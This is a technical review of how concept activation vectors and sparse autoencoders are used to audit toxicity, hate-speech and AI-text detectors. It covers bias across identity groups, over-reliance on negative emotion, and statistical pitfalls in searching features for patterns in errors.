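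Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network could do well only by using the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people used maps of important pixels to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, and they were right only 52% of the time, which is about chance.

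The standard score counts how often the derivative is positive and ignores its size, so a detector that barely responds to anger can score 1 if it responds in the same direction every time. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use the size instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) does so by averaging the derivatives over all texts that the model gives the label. In their 2023 paper, Nejadgholi and colleagues add up only the positive ones:

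$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{mag} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X,\; S_C(x) > 0} S_C(x)$$

Suppose the derivatives for four texts are +0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. The standard score is 0.5, the 2021 magnitude is 0 and the 2023 magnitude is 0.1. Increases and decreases don't cancel in the 2023 version, so even a direction with no overall effect gets a magnitude above zero. This makes the comparison with random concepts essential.

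### Sentiment in a toxicity detector

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) tests a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The detector's developers trained it on 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform to give separate scores for toxicity and for subtypes such as insult, threat and identity attack. They also designed the training to reduce bias against identity groups.

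The researchers took 100 common adjectives at each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and put them into the template "They are [word]". These sentences are hard to label as toxic or harmless without context, since "They are terrible" could refer to immigrants or to computers. For each level, the researchers made 100 CAVs, each from 50 randomly chosen sentences, and computed the scores on 1,000 random tweets.

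For the toxicity label, very negative words scored 0.87 and negative words 0.47. Neutral, positive and very positive words all scored 0. The insult label behaved similarly, with 0.92 for very negative words and 0.77 for negative words. The labels for obscenity, threats and identity attacks hardly responded to sentiment. As controls, the researchers tested sentences containing swear words, which scored 0.88 for toxicity, and random tweets, which scored 0.

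The scores of 0 are easy to misread, because the researchers found the CAVs by averaging the activations of the 50 sentences instead of training a classifier. Such an average includes what the sentences share with all other text, as well as their sentiment. The score of 0 for random tweets means that a step towards the average tweet never made another tweet look more toxic, and presumably made it look less toxic. The baseline in this study is therefore 0, instead of 0.5 as in the original version of TCAV, where a score of 0.47 would mean almost no effect. Here, the score of 0.47 for negative words is a clear effect, and the score of 0 for positive words doesn't show that the detector ignores them.

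A direct check supports the main finding. When the researchers added the template sentences to random tweets, the predicted probability of toxicity rose by an average of 0.22 for very negative words and 0.12 for negative ones. It changed by 0.01 or less for the other three sentiment levels.

Nejadgholi and colleagues then mixed very negative and very positive sentences into a single concept. Adding these sentences raised the probability by 0.11, nearly as much as negative sentences alone did, but the TCAV score was only 0.01. They take this as evidence that TCAV responds only to concepts the model has learned as coherent features. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of sentence pull the average in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Under either explanation, TCAV can miss a real effect when the examples are badly mixed.

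### Adding an identity group

In a second experiment the researchers replaced "They" with the name of a group. These are the TCAV scores for the toxicity label:

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
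| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "these people", the detector responds to sentiment as one would hope. For gay people and Black people, sentiment makes almost no difference, and a compliment moves a tweet towards "toxic" nearly as reliably as an insult does. The results for Muslims fall in between. The subtype scores also follow stereotypes. The "sexually explicit" label scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for gay people at every level of sentiment and 0 for every other group. The threat label responded noticeably only to Muslims, scoring 0.33 with very negative words and 0.20 even with neutral ones.

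For disabled people, the detector may make the opposite error and miss abuse. Negative words about them scored 0.01 for toxicity, and the "identity attack" label scored 0 at every level of sentiment. Nejadgholi and colleagues write that the model isn't sensitive even to very negative sentiment about disabled people, but their results show some sensitivity, with very negative words scoring 0.41 for toxicity and 0.70 for insult. This response is weaker and less consistent than for other groups.

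The paper treats these differences as a failure of procedural fairness, which it takes to require that a classifier not ignore or overuse a feature for some groups compared with others. The finding is more significant because the detector's training had already targeted bias. A developer can narrow the gaps in error rates between groups and still leave a model that handles the same evidence differently depending on which group it concerns.

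But these scores show only the direction of an effect. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that "Black people are wonderful" will make a conversation more likely to be labeled toxic, but they don't report how much more likely. A tiny increase would rarely push a harmless post over a threshold. The pattern in the table is a good reason to measure false positives on friendly posts about these groups, but it can't replace that measurement.

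### When emotion settles the label

An abuse detector should respond to negative sentiment, so a high TCAV score for that concept is not a fault in itself. In a 2023 paper, Nejadgholi and colleagues tried to identify detectors that rely on it too heavily. They call this over-reliance false global sufficiency, because the classifier treats the concept as sufficient for the label. Detecting it requires texts that contain the concept in both abusive and harmless uses.

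For their first test, they took such texts from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which has 3,728 short cases grouped into 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, and eleven contain harmless texts that closely resemble them. To design the tests, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several of these employees worried that detectors would flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. Five annotators labelled each case, and Röttger and colleagues dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

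One test consists of hateful statements such as "[group] are disgusting", and another consists of replies such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." In 2020, Google's Perspective API got 96% of the statements right but only 18% of the replies. Two BERT classifiers got 84% and 89% of the statements right, and about 30% of the replies.

Nejadgholi and colleagues ran 140 cases from each of these tests through three RoBERTa detectors, which they name after their training data. "Civil Comments" is the model from the 2022 study. "Jigsaw" was trained on the same comments plus 160,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "TweetEval" was first given general training on 58 million tweets, then trained to detect offensive language on only about 12,000 labelled ones.

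Because platforms choose different thresholds, the researchers computed each detector's accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and took the area under that curve. Their measure of false sufficiency is 1 minus the area. The measure has a simpler form. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the detector gives to an abusive text and $p_h$ the probability that it gives to a harmless one. With equal numbers of each, the accuracy at threshold *t* is

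$$A(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(p_a > t) + P(p_h \le t)\right]$$

Averaged over all thresholds, the first term becomes the mean of $p_a$ and the second becomes 1 minus the mean of $p_h$, so

$$\text{false sufficiency} = 1 - \int_0^1 A(t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (\bar{p}_a - \bar{p}_h)\right]$$

The measure therefore depends only on the gap between the two average probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect and fully confident detector and 0.5 for one that gives both kinds of text the same average probability. Civil Comments scored 0.41 (a gap of 0.18), Jigsaw 0.40 (0.20) and TweetEval 0.50 (about zero). TweetEval thus gave texts objecting to an insult about the same average probability of being offensive as texts using it.

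One weakness of this score is that a bad result can come from missed abuse as well as from false alarms. A detector that gives every text a probability of 0.05 also scores 0.5, although it flags nothing and can't be over-relying on anything. On the same pair of HateCheck tests, a commercial service called SiftNinja got 79% of the replies right but none of the hateful statements. For the three RoBERTa detectors on HateCheck, the cause is clearly false alarms, because all three flagged most texts of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds.

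### Comparing TCAV with the challenge sets

Nejadgholi and colleagues propose TCAV as a replacement for challenge sets, which take work to write, because it needs only a list of words. To represent the concept of describing a protected group with negative emotion, they put several hundred words for disgust and anger into sentences such as "Muslims are [word]". This time they found the CAVs by training linear classifiers, with random tweets as the comparison. The magnitudes were 0.05 for Civil Comments, 0.04 for Jigsaw and 0.15 for TweetEval. The order is the same as on HateCheck, though Civil Comments and Jigsaw are nearly tied on both measures.

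A second experiment tested emotion separately from protected groups. The researchers filled the template "They are [word]" with words for disgust, anger, sadness and fear, and wrote a new challenge set about groups such as teachers, football players and "my neighbours". The table compares false sufficiency on this challenge set with TCAV magnitude. For both measures, higher numbers are supposed to indicate more over-reliance.

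| | False sufficiency: Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval | TCAV magnitude: Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The two methods agree that TweetEval is the worst of the three detectors for every emotion, but the rest of the table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the methods agree. Their agreement on TweetEval is weak evidence, because with only three detectors, two unrelated rankings would pick the same one as worst a third of the time. For all four emotions, the challenge set ranks Jigsaw as better than Civil Comments, while TCAV magnitude ranks it as worse, so a developer choosing between those two would make the opposite choice depending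 on the method.

The mismatch between TCAV magnitude and performance on the challenge set is clearest for anger. The Civil Comments and TweetEval detectors do about equally badly, at 0.35 and 0.36, yet TweetEval's magnitude is more than eight times as large. Magnitude doesn't track performance across emotions within a single detector either. Disgust has the largest magnitude in both Civil Comments and Jigsaw, but both detectors do best on it.

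Several things could explain the mismatch. Civil Comments may do badly on anger because it misses angry abuse, which would fit its low magnitude. The paper doesn't report false positives and false negatives separately for this challenge set, so its results can't confirm this. The detectors' raw scores may also differ in scale. TCAV magnitude measures the change in the raw score, so a model whose raw scores run from −10 to 10 will tend to have larger derivatives than one whose scores run from −2 to 2, even if it doesn't rely more on emotion.

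The challenge set contains 80 sentences per emotion, but they come from only ten templates. The emotion words also differ between the abusive and harmless sentences. For anger, one abusive template is "All [group] are abhorrent" and one harmless template is "[group] were infuriated by the injustice". A detector could separate these by learning that "abhorrent" is an insult and "infuriated" is not, without considering the context. HateCheck is a fairer test of context because it uses "disgusting" in both abusive and harmless sentences. This difference may partly explain why Civil Comments and Jigsaw did so much better on the new sentences about disgust than on HateCheck.

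Neither method is therefore reliable enough to judge the other by. The evidence that TweetEval over-relies on negative emotion is fairly good, since it comes from both TCAV and HateCheck, but there is only weak evidence that TCAV could replace a challenge set.

### What the example sentences put into the direction

The two Canadian studies give different impressions of the same Civil Comments detector. In 2022, its toxicity scores were at least 0.97 for very negative words about women, Muslims and four other groups. In 2023, its standard TCAV score was 0.67 for a concept made up of disgust and anger words about the same groups, which was not significantly different from the scores for random concepts. For the second study, the researchers changed the word lists, pooled the groups, and switched from averaging to training a classifier against random tweets.

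Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, explain why the comparison texts matter. One common kind of CAV is simply the average activation of the concept texts minus the average activation of the others, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[v_C] = \mu_{concept} - \mu_{other}$$

Anything that distinguishes the two sets of texts ends up in the vector. "Muslims are disgusting" differs from a random tweet in expressing disgust, but also in mentioning a religious group, being three words long and making a general claim about people. The choice of comparison texts is fairly arbitrary, and Schnoor and colleagues show that someone could exploit this. They attacked an image classifier by manipulating a CAV so that its sensitivity scores shifted in directions they had chosen.

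The first experiment of 2023 therefore can't separate emotion from identity. In the 2022 results, the same detector gave neutral words about Muslims a toxicity score of 0.96, so a high score for "Muslims are disgusting" may have nothing to do with disgust. Kim and colleagues describe a better design, the relative CAV, in which the classifier learns to separate two related concepts. If the comparison texts were sentences such as "Muslims are tall", the effects of group, length and grammar would mostly cancel out.

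Even a careful comparison may leave concepts entangled. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows with image models that a CAV can represent several related concepts at once, so a score for one includes the effect of another. The paper recommends checking whether the CAVs for related concepts are related in the expected way. It also shows that a concept's CAVs at different layers are not equivalent and recommends computing them at several layers, whereas both Canadian studies used only one.

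Random sampling adds noise to both the CAV and the TCAV score. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on several kinds of model, including classifiers of film reviews. The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way, because it depends on the sign of each derivative, and derivatives close to zero keep changing sign however precise the CAV is. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from many separate runs of modest size, since averaging over *s* independent runs divides the variance of a single run by *s*.

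This noise can be large. In the 2023 study, random concepts for TweetEval and Jigsaw had an average standard score of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a single random CAV could easily score 1. Averaging 100 independent runs would reduce that standard deviation to 0.04, but the runs in the 2022 study were not independent. Each used 50 of the same 100 sentences, so any two runs shared about half of their examples. The small spread reported for many of the scores therefore doesn't cover the uncertainty from choosing those 100 words.

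### Anger that nobody tested

The templates also limit which emotions the studies test. "They are disgusting" expresses contempt for a group, and "They are infuriated" reports a group's feelings. Neither study tested sentences in which writers express their own anger at somebody's conduct, such as "I'm shaking with rage" in the post about the clinic that turned away a Sikh patient. This is probably the most important case for people who report discrimination, and the 2023 paper lists negative emotion expressed by the writer among the variations that future work should investigate.

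A developer could test for reliance on anger by comparing first-person sentences such as "I'm furious about this" with calm ones such as "I'm writing about this". A result near the random baseline would still be ambiguous, because TCAV assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction. If a detector represents anger at a landlord and anger at a minority differently, a single CAV may capture neither. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also warn that their scores are useful only for comparing classifiers and that a clean result does not show that a model has no flaws.

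Like any probe, a CAV also requires someone to name the concept first. The Canadian researchers tested emotion because they already suspected it, and CAVs for disgust and fear would not reveal a cause of false alarms that nobody had thought of.

### Current moderation models

Both studies tested RoBERTa detectors, now an old design, but newer audits still find the errors that motivated the studies. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the tweets that the best available supervised detectors in each language scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of the top 0.5% were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group, and these caused most of the false positives. The detectors also flagged tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it. The study also evaluated GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, and concluded that in every language, fully automated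 moderation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate.

Language models prompted to classify posts still have difficulty with counter-speech. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), three such models performed worst on the HateCheck texts that oppose hate, such as one that calls people bigots for saying "I hate gay people". The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited also flagged too much counter-speech.

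These results fit the idea that strong negative language outweighs context, but they don't establish it. A counter-speech example usually contains a hostile phrase, a group's name and an emotional word, and any of them could be responsible. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation by language models, gives another case, a harmless post by someone who found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not. The two models that flagged it may have reacted to the disclosure of an identity or to the mention of hardship, and we can't tell which from their outputs alone.

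No published study appears to have tested emotion directions inside a current guard model, although the methods for doing so exist. Wenkmann and Garreau used film reviews to compute CAVs in SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. *Safety-Flag* measures a guard model's confidence from the probabilities of its two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and the difference between the answers' raw scores could serve as the *h* in the TCAV formula. *Policy Over Purpose* compares moderation models' verdicts on reclaimed slurs with those of the general-purpose models they were built from. Where the weights of both models are public, as with Google's ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, researchers could run the same emotion test on both and find out whether safety training strengthened the link between anger and abuse.

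## Searching learned features for patterns in errors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn features without anyone naming the concepts in advance, so a developer can use one to look for features that are active unusually often when the classifier is wrong. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially well suited to this kind of search. They accept that simpler methods often do better when the concept is already known, but those methods are less able to list concepts nobody has specified. One use they propose is finding unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs.

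To search for patterns in errors, the developer first trains an SAE on the classifier's activations at one layer. The developer then runs labelled texts through the classifier and the SAE, and records which texts activate each feature and whether the classifier labelled them correctly. Next, the developer ranks the features by the classifier's error rate on the texts that activate them, or by the rate of one kind of error, such as labelling harmless posts abusive. Finally, the developer reads the texts that activate the highest-ranked features and tries to work out what they have in common.

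A similar search is possible without the classifier's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues) selects SAE features that predict some property of a text and turns each one into a hypothesis in plain language. On real datasets, this method produced twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods it was compared with. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of these hypotheses, that mentions of food safety go with lower restaurant ratings. An auditor could study a commercial moderation service from the outside by looking for features that predict which posts it gets wrong. Because the features would come from a different model, they would describe those posts and not what the service computed.

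### Ranking features by type of error

Kerrigan and colleagues built the search into a visual tool called SAEfarer. They demonstrate it on the BERT news classifier, which sorts articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The classifier's SAE has 6,144 features. An article counts as activating a feature if at least one of its tokens does. For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts the activating articles by predicted label and true label.

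The user chooses a predicted label *a* and a true label *b*, and the tool ranks every feature *j* by

$$r_j(a,b) = \frac{\text{articles that activate } j \text{, have true label } b \text{ and get label } a}{\text{articles that activate } j}$$

Choosing "Business" as the predicted label and "Sci/Tech" as the true one shows the features most strongly associated with that mistake. The wildcard "any" matches every label, and the wildcard "different" matches every label except the one it is paired with. Choosing "any" as the predicted label and "different" as the true one therefore ranks features by their overall error rate.

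Some of the features were easy to understand, such as one for sports statistics, one for Nintendo games consoles and one for discussion of hostages. Others were spurious or hard to interpret.

The denominator in this formula can mislead someone who is looking for unfair treatment. Suppose a developer applies the same ranking to an abuse detector and compares two features, with these invented counts:

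| | Reports of discrimination | Insults |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that activate the feature | 200 | 200 |
| Non-abusive posts among them | 150 | 60 |
| of which flagged | 45 | 40 |
| Ranking score (flagged but non-abusive, out of all 200) | 22.5% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 67% |

The ranking puts the discrimination feature first, but a harmless post is more than twice as likely to be flagged if it activates the insult feature than if it activates the discrimination feature. The insult feature ranks lower because the denominator includes all posts that activate it, and most of those are abusive. A developer who wants to find harmless posts at risk should divide by the non-abusive posts only.

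### From a ranking to an interpretation

Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five PhD students who research interpretability or explainability. After a tutorial and some practice, each student had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier. The students generally found the rankings helpful, though it wasn't obvious how to sort by error rate. They gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which corresponds to "good".

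Some students complained that they could not tell model errors from wrong labels, because the tool shows only a few tokens around the point where a feature is most active. Students often asked to see the whole article. If the labels are wrong, the search is still useful because it finds a cluster of similar articles for someone to relabel.

Short snippets also made features hard to test. When a student pasted a snippet into the tool, the feature could activate differently than it had in the original article, because its activation there had depended on words outside the snippet. One student thought the quality of the SAE would limit the tool, and felt that this SAE was not very good. Most students wanted to see all the features active on a given text, which is also what someone would need to explain a single decision.

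The rankings treat weak and strong activations alike, which can also mislead developers. One feature's strongest examples were all about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker examples included the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise and a sentence in which "shuttled" had nothing to do with space. A developer who reads only the strongest examples will name the feature "Space Shuttle" and may then attribute the classifier's errors on other articles to that topic. SAEfarer's detailed view helps by plotting the model's predictions against activation strength. Calculating the error rate separately for strong and weak activations would be a more direct check.

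The students explored freely rather than looking for a known fault, so the study offers evidence about SAEfarer's usability but not about whether its users reach correct conclusions.

### Features that look bad by luck

With thousands of features to rank, some will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 8% of texts wrong, each of 6,144 features is active on 20 texts, and no feature has anything to do with the errors. The number of errors among a feature's 20 texts then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of five or more is

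$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.08^k\, 0.92^{20-k} \approx 0.018$$

That probability is small for one feature, but across 6,144 features we would expect about 113 to have an error rate of at least 25%, three times the average.

| Errors among 20 texts | Probability for one feature | Features expected by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1.8% | 113 |
| 6 or more | 0.38% | 23 |
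| 7 or more | 0.064% | 4 |
| 8 or more | 0.0088% | 0.5 |
| 9 or more | 0.0010% | 0.06 |

The few features at the top of the ranking would probably have seven or eight errors each. People are good at finding a theme in any handful of texts, so a developer who read those examples might well form a convincing story about why the classifier fails.

Ranking features by error rate is unreliable for rare features. A feature that is active on only one text has an error rate of either 0% or 100%, so it ranks at the top if the classifier got that text wrong. Requiring each feature to be active on a minimum number of texts avoids this, but it also removes features for topics or groups that seldom appear in the data. To study errors on posts about a small religious group, for example, a developer may have to collect more of those posts.

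Features that rank highly by chance also tend to come in clusters. The news articles average 38 words, and 8 features are active per token, so a single misclassified article can count as an error for about 300 features. A few odd articles could raise many features in the ranking at once, and those features would look like independent evidence even though they reflect the same few errors.

### Checking on new texts and correcting for many tests

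The simplest protection against chance results is to divide the labelled texts in two before starting. The developer ranks the features on one part, writes down which ones look suspicious, and calculates their error rates again on the other part. If the 113 features that showed five or more errors by chance in the example were each active on another 20 texts, only about two would do so again. A feature with a true error rate of 40% would show five or more errors 95% of the time.

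The developer should report the error rate from the second part. The rate from the first part is biased upwards, because the developer chose the feature for its high error rate there. Twenty new texts are also too few to confirm a moderate problem. If a feature's true error rate were 20%, two and a half times the average, twenty texts would include five or more errors only 37% of the time.

Some researchers already divide their data this way. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity detector made from SAE features that are active much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. Its developers pick the features on one set of texts and apply them unchanged to another. Guo and colleagues chose features using 7,063 prompts and used 1,755 others to measure the effects of interventions.

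A developer with too few texts to divide can use a stricter standard of evidence instead. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among everything reported. For each feature, the developer calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least that many errors by luck. The developer then sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

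$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

where *q* is the tolerated share, say 10%. The first *k* features count as findings. In the example, a feature with nine errors out of 20 would pass by itself. Eight errors would be enough only if at least six features had that many, since luck alone should produce about half a feature at that level. Five errors would almost never be enough. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and features that share the same misclassified texts may not meet that condition.

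*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses another correction, called knockoffs, to find features related to sentiment in a small language model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. For each real feature, the method creates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the labels. It trains a sentiment classifier on real and fake features together, then subtracts the size of each fake feature's weight from the size of the real one's. If a real feature is useless, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with negative differences of a given size therefore estimates how many useless features have positive differences of that size.

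Enkhbayar tested 512 features and kept 129, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. A useful feature can fail the test because it duplicates another or because there are too few sentences to detect its effect, so the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that about 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. The 10% limit is only approximate because the method draws the fake features from a normal distribution, whereas SAE features are zero on most texts and never negative.

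To adapt this test to an error search, a developer would need to change the target from whether the review was positive to whether the classifier was wrong. The developer would also need a different way to choose which features to test. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which would probably exclude a feature for a rarely mentioned group.

### Training a few features to match the classifier's labels

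A developer can also reduce the risk of chance findings by searching fewer features. Le Bail and colleagues' method, ClassifSAE, aims to collect the information that matters for the label in about 20 features. With 20 features and the numbers above, an average of 0.4 features would have five or more errors by chance.

Much of what an ordinary SAE learns to rebuild has no bearing on the label. Le Bail and colleagues train theirs on one vector per text, taken from the token that the model uses to decide. They set aside a small subset of the SAE's units and train a simple classifier, at the same time as the SAE, to predict the model's label from that subset alone. The combined loss is

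$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{SAE} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{class} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{sparse}$$

The first term is mainly the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the simple classifier's error in predicting the label the model chose, and it has 100 times the weight of the other two. Because that label may be wrong, the features should reflect the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

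The third term discourages features that are active on too many texts. Training processes 500 texts at a time, and each feature can be active on 50 of them without penalty. The penalty is the feature's total activity on the rest. Le Bail and colleagues added this term because some features were active on a very large share of the texts and largely duplicated one another.

They tested the method on seven language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and on four datasets:

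| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Four news topics | 120,000 | 7,600 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| TweetEval Offensive | Offensive or inoffensive tweets | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| TweetEval Sentiment | Positive, negative or neutral tweets | 45,600 | 14,300 |

Their main comparison is with HI-Concept, an earlier method that removes random sets of features during training and rewards features whose removal changes the model's predictions. They measured how often removing one feature changed the label of the texts in which it was active. They also measured coherence, which is how similar in meaning those texts were according to a separate language model, adjusted for the typical similarity within each dataset. These are the averages over the four datasets:

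| Model | Labels changed: ClassifSAE | HI-Concept | Coherence: ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10% | 30% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 14% | 34% | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-410M | 14% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-1B | 15% | 17% | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-J | 12% | 26% | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 16% | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 7% | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Le Bail and colleagues see this as a trade-off between features that people can interpret and features that influence the label. Six of the seven models show this trade-off. On Llama 3.1, the largest, ClassifSAE did better on both measures, so the trade-off doesn't always hold. ClassifSAE also trained faster on Llama 3.1, taking 14 minutes on the news data compared with 84 for HI-Concept.

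Part of the difference in coherence comes from how broad the features are. HI-Concept's features were active on 39% to 62% of texts, depending on the model, while ClassifSAE's were active on about 10%. Texts that share a feature active on half the dataset can hardly be much more alike than texts chosen from it at random. The measure may also favour topics over tone. Offensive tweets about football and politics could activate the same feature for contempt, but a model that compares the meaning of whole texts might rate them as dissimilar.

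In one test, on Pythia-1B and the news data, the researchers removed growing numbers of the features associated with each topic. Removing an ordinary SAE's features did less damage at first than removing ClassifSAE's, but about the same damage once all of a topic's features were gone. The ordinary SAE had apparently spread the same information over several overlapping features, and this kind of redundancy makes removing one feature at a time misleading.

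With only 20 features, ClassifSAE might not have one for posts by or about a small group, because such a feature contributes little to predicting the label over the whole dataset. ClassifSAE is therefore better suited to finding a classifier's main tendencies, and a large SAE is better suited to finding rare problems, if the developer has enough texts to rule out chance.

In *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to classifiers fine-tuned to detect hate speech or deepfakes. They note that such classifiers are typically smaller than the language models used in most SAE research. The SAEs produced meaningful explanations, but the researchers concluded that critical challenges must be solved before the method is useful in practice.

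### Cues that cause no errors in the test data

Ranking features by error rate can miss a spurious cue. If the cue correlates with the label in both the training and test data, relying on it gives correct answers, and the feature that represents it will have a low error rate. To find such a cue, a developer has to examine the features the classifier relies on most, regardless of their error rates.

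In an early example from Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests related to bioweapons, using SAE features as inputs and machine-written examples as training data. Among the features with the largest weights, they often found one that counted strongly towards "harmless" and was active on text about the formatting of academic publications, which has no obvious bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

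The feature was active in 10–15% of the examples in three machine-written datasets, mostly in harmless ones, so the classifier had learned a real pattern in its data. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the machine-written datasets and stayed about the same on prompts written by people. Testing on held-out examples from the same source would have confirmed that the feature was useful. A developer can discover that a cue is spurious only by judging whether it makes sense as a reason for the classification or by testing it on data from another source.

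Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their results as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting. They also found that a classifier trained only on what the SAE failed to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the features, which is a reason not to rely on features alone. The classifier may have done well because traces of each feature remain in what the SAE missed.

Dugan and colleagues developed this approach further in detectors that label a text as human-written or AI-written. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 model as a detector, trained SAEs on its activations at four layers, and had another language model write a short description of each feature. They tested each description by having a language model use it to predict how strongly the feature would activate on 50 documents. They kept only the features whose predicted activations correlated well with the real ones,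 usually above 0.7, and trained a new linear classifier on those.

The new detector's score is a weighted sum of described features, so its explanations match what it computed, as long as the descriptions are accurate. On texts like those in its training data, it ranked an AI-written text above a human-written one 99.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the original detector. On one set of unfamiliar texts, the new detector's figure fell to 82.4% and the original's to 85.6%. A third detector, built on features of Gemma 2 before fine-tuning, reached 95.3% on the same unfamiliar texts. During fine-tuning, the original detector may have learned cues that worked only on texts like its training data, and the new detector would have the same weakness because it uses the original's features.

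To test the explanations, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time. They then compared each feature's calculated importance with the change in the detector's score. With the 0.7 threshold, the correlation was about 0.8 for academic peer reviews and between 0.41 and 0.62 for more varied texts. The descriptions therefore capture much of what affects these detectors' scores, though less reliably when the texts are more varied.

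The peer review detectors were almost perfect, which made the researchers suspect that the task was artificially easy. Their most influential features included these:

| Feature | Counts towards | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | AI (GPT-4o) | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | AI (Llama 3.1) | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
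| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, and all four would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. It is less clear whether they are proper reasons to call a review AI-written. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk might count as a proper reason if AI-written text shows it consistently across contexts, and they would let the people who run a detector decide case by case. The double colons look like a weak reason because they may come from the prompt given to GPT-4o for this dataset, and a different prompt could remove them. The word "I" is a plausible sign of a human author, but a detector that relies on it would be more likely to mistake impersonal human writing for AI text.

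### From a pattern to a cause

A feature can be correlated with errors without causing them. In the post about the clinic that turned away a Sikh patient, the report of injustice lowered the abuse score by 0.6, while anger and the mention of a religious group raised it. If the detector wrongly flags many posts like that one, the injustice feature will be active in most of them and will rank near the top of the features associated with false positives. A developer who switched it off would raise the abuse scores of these posts and make the problem worse. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show only correlation.

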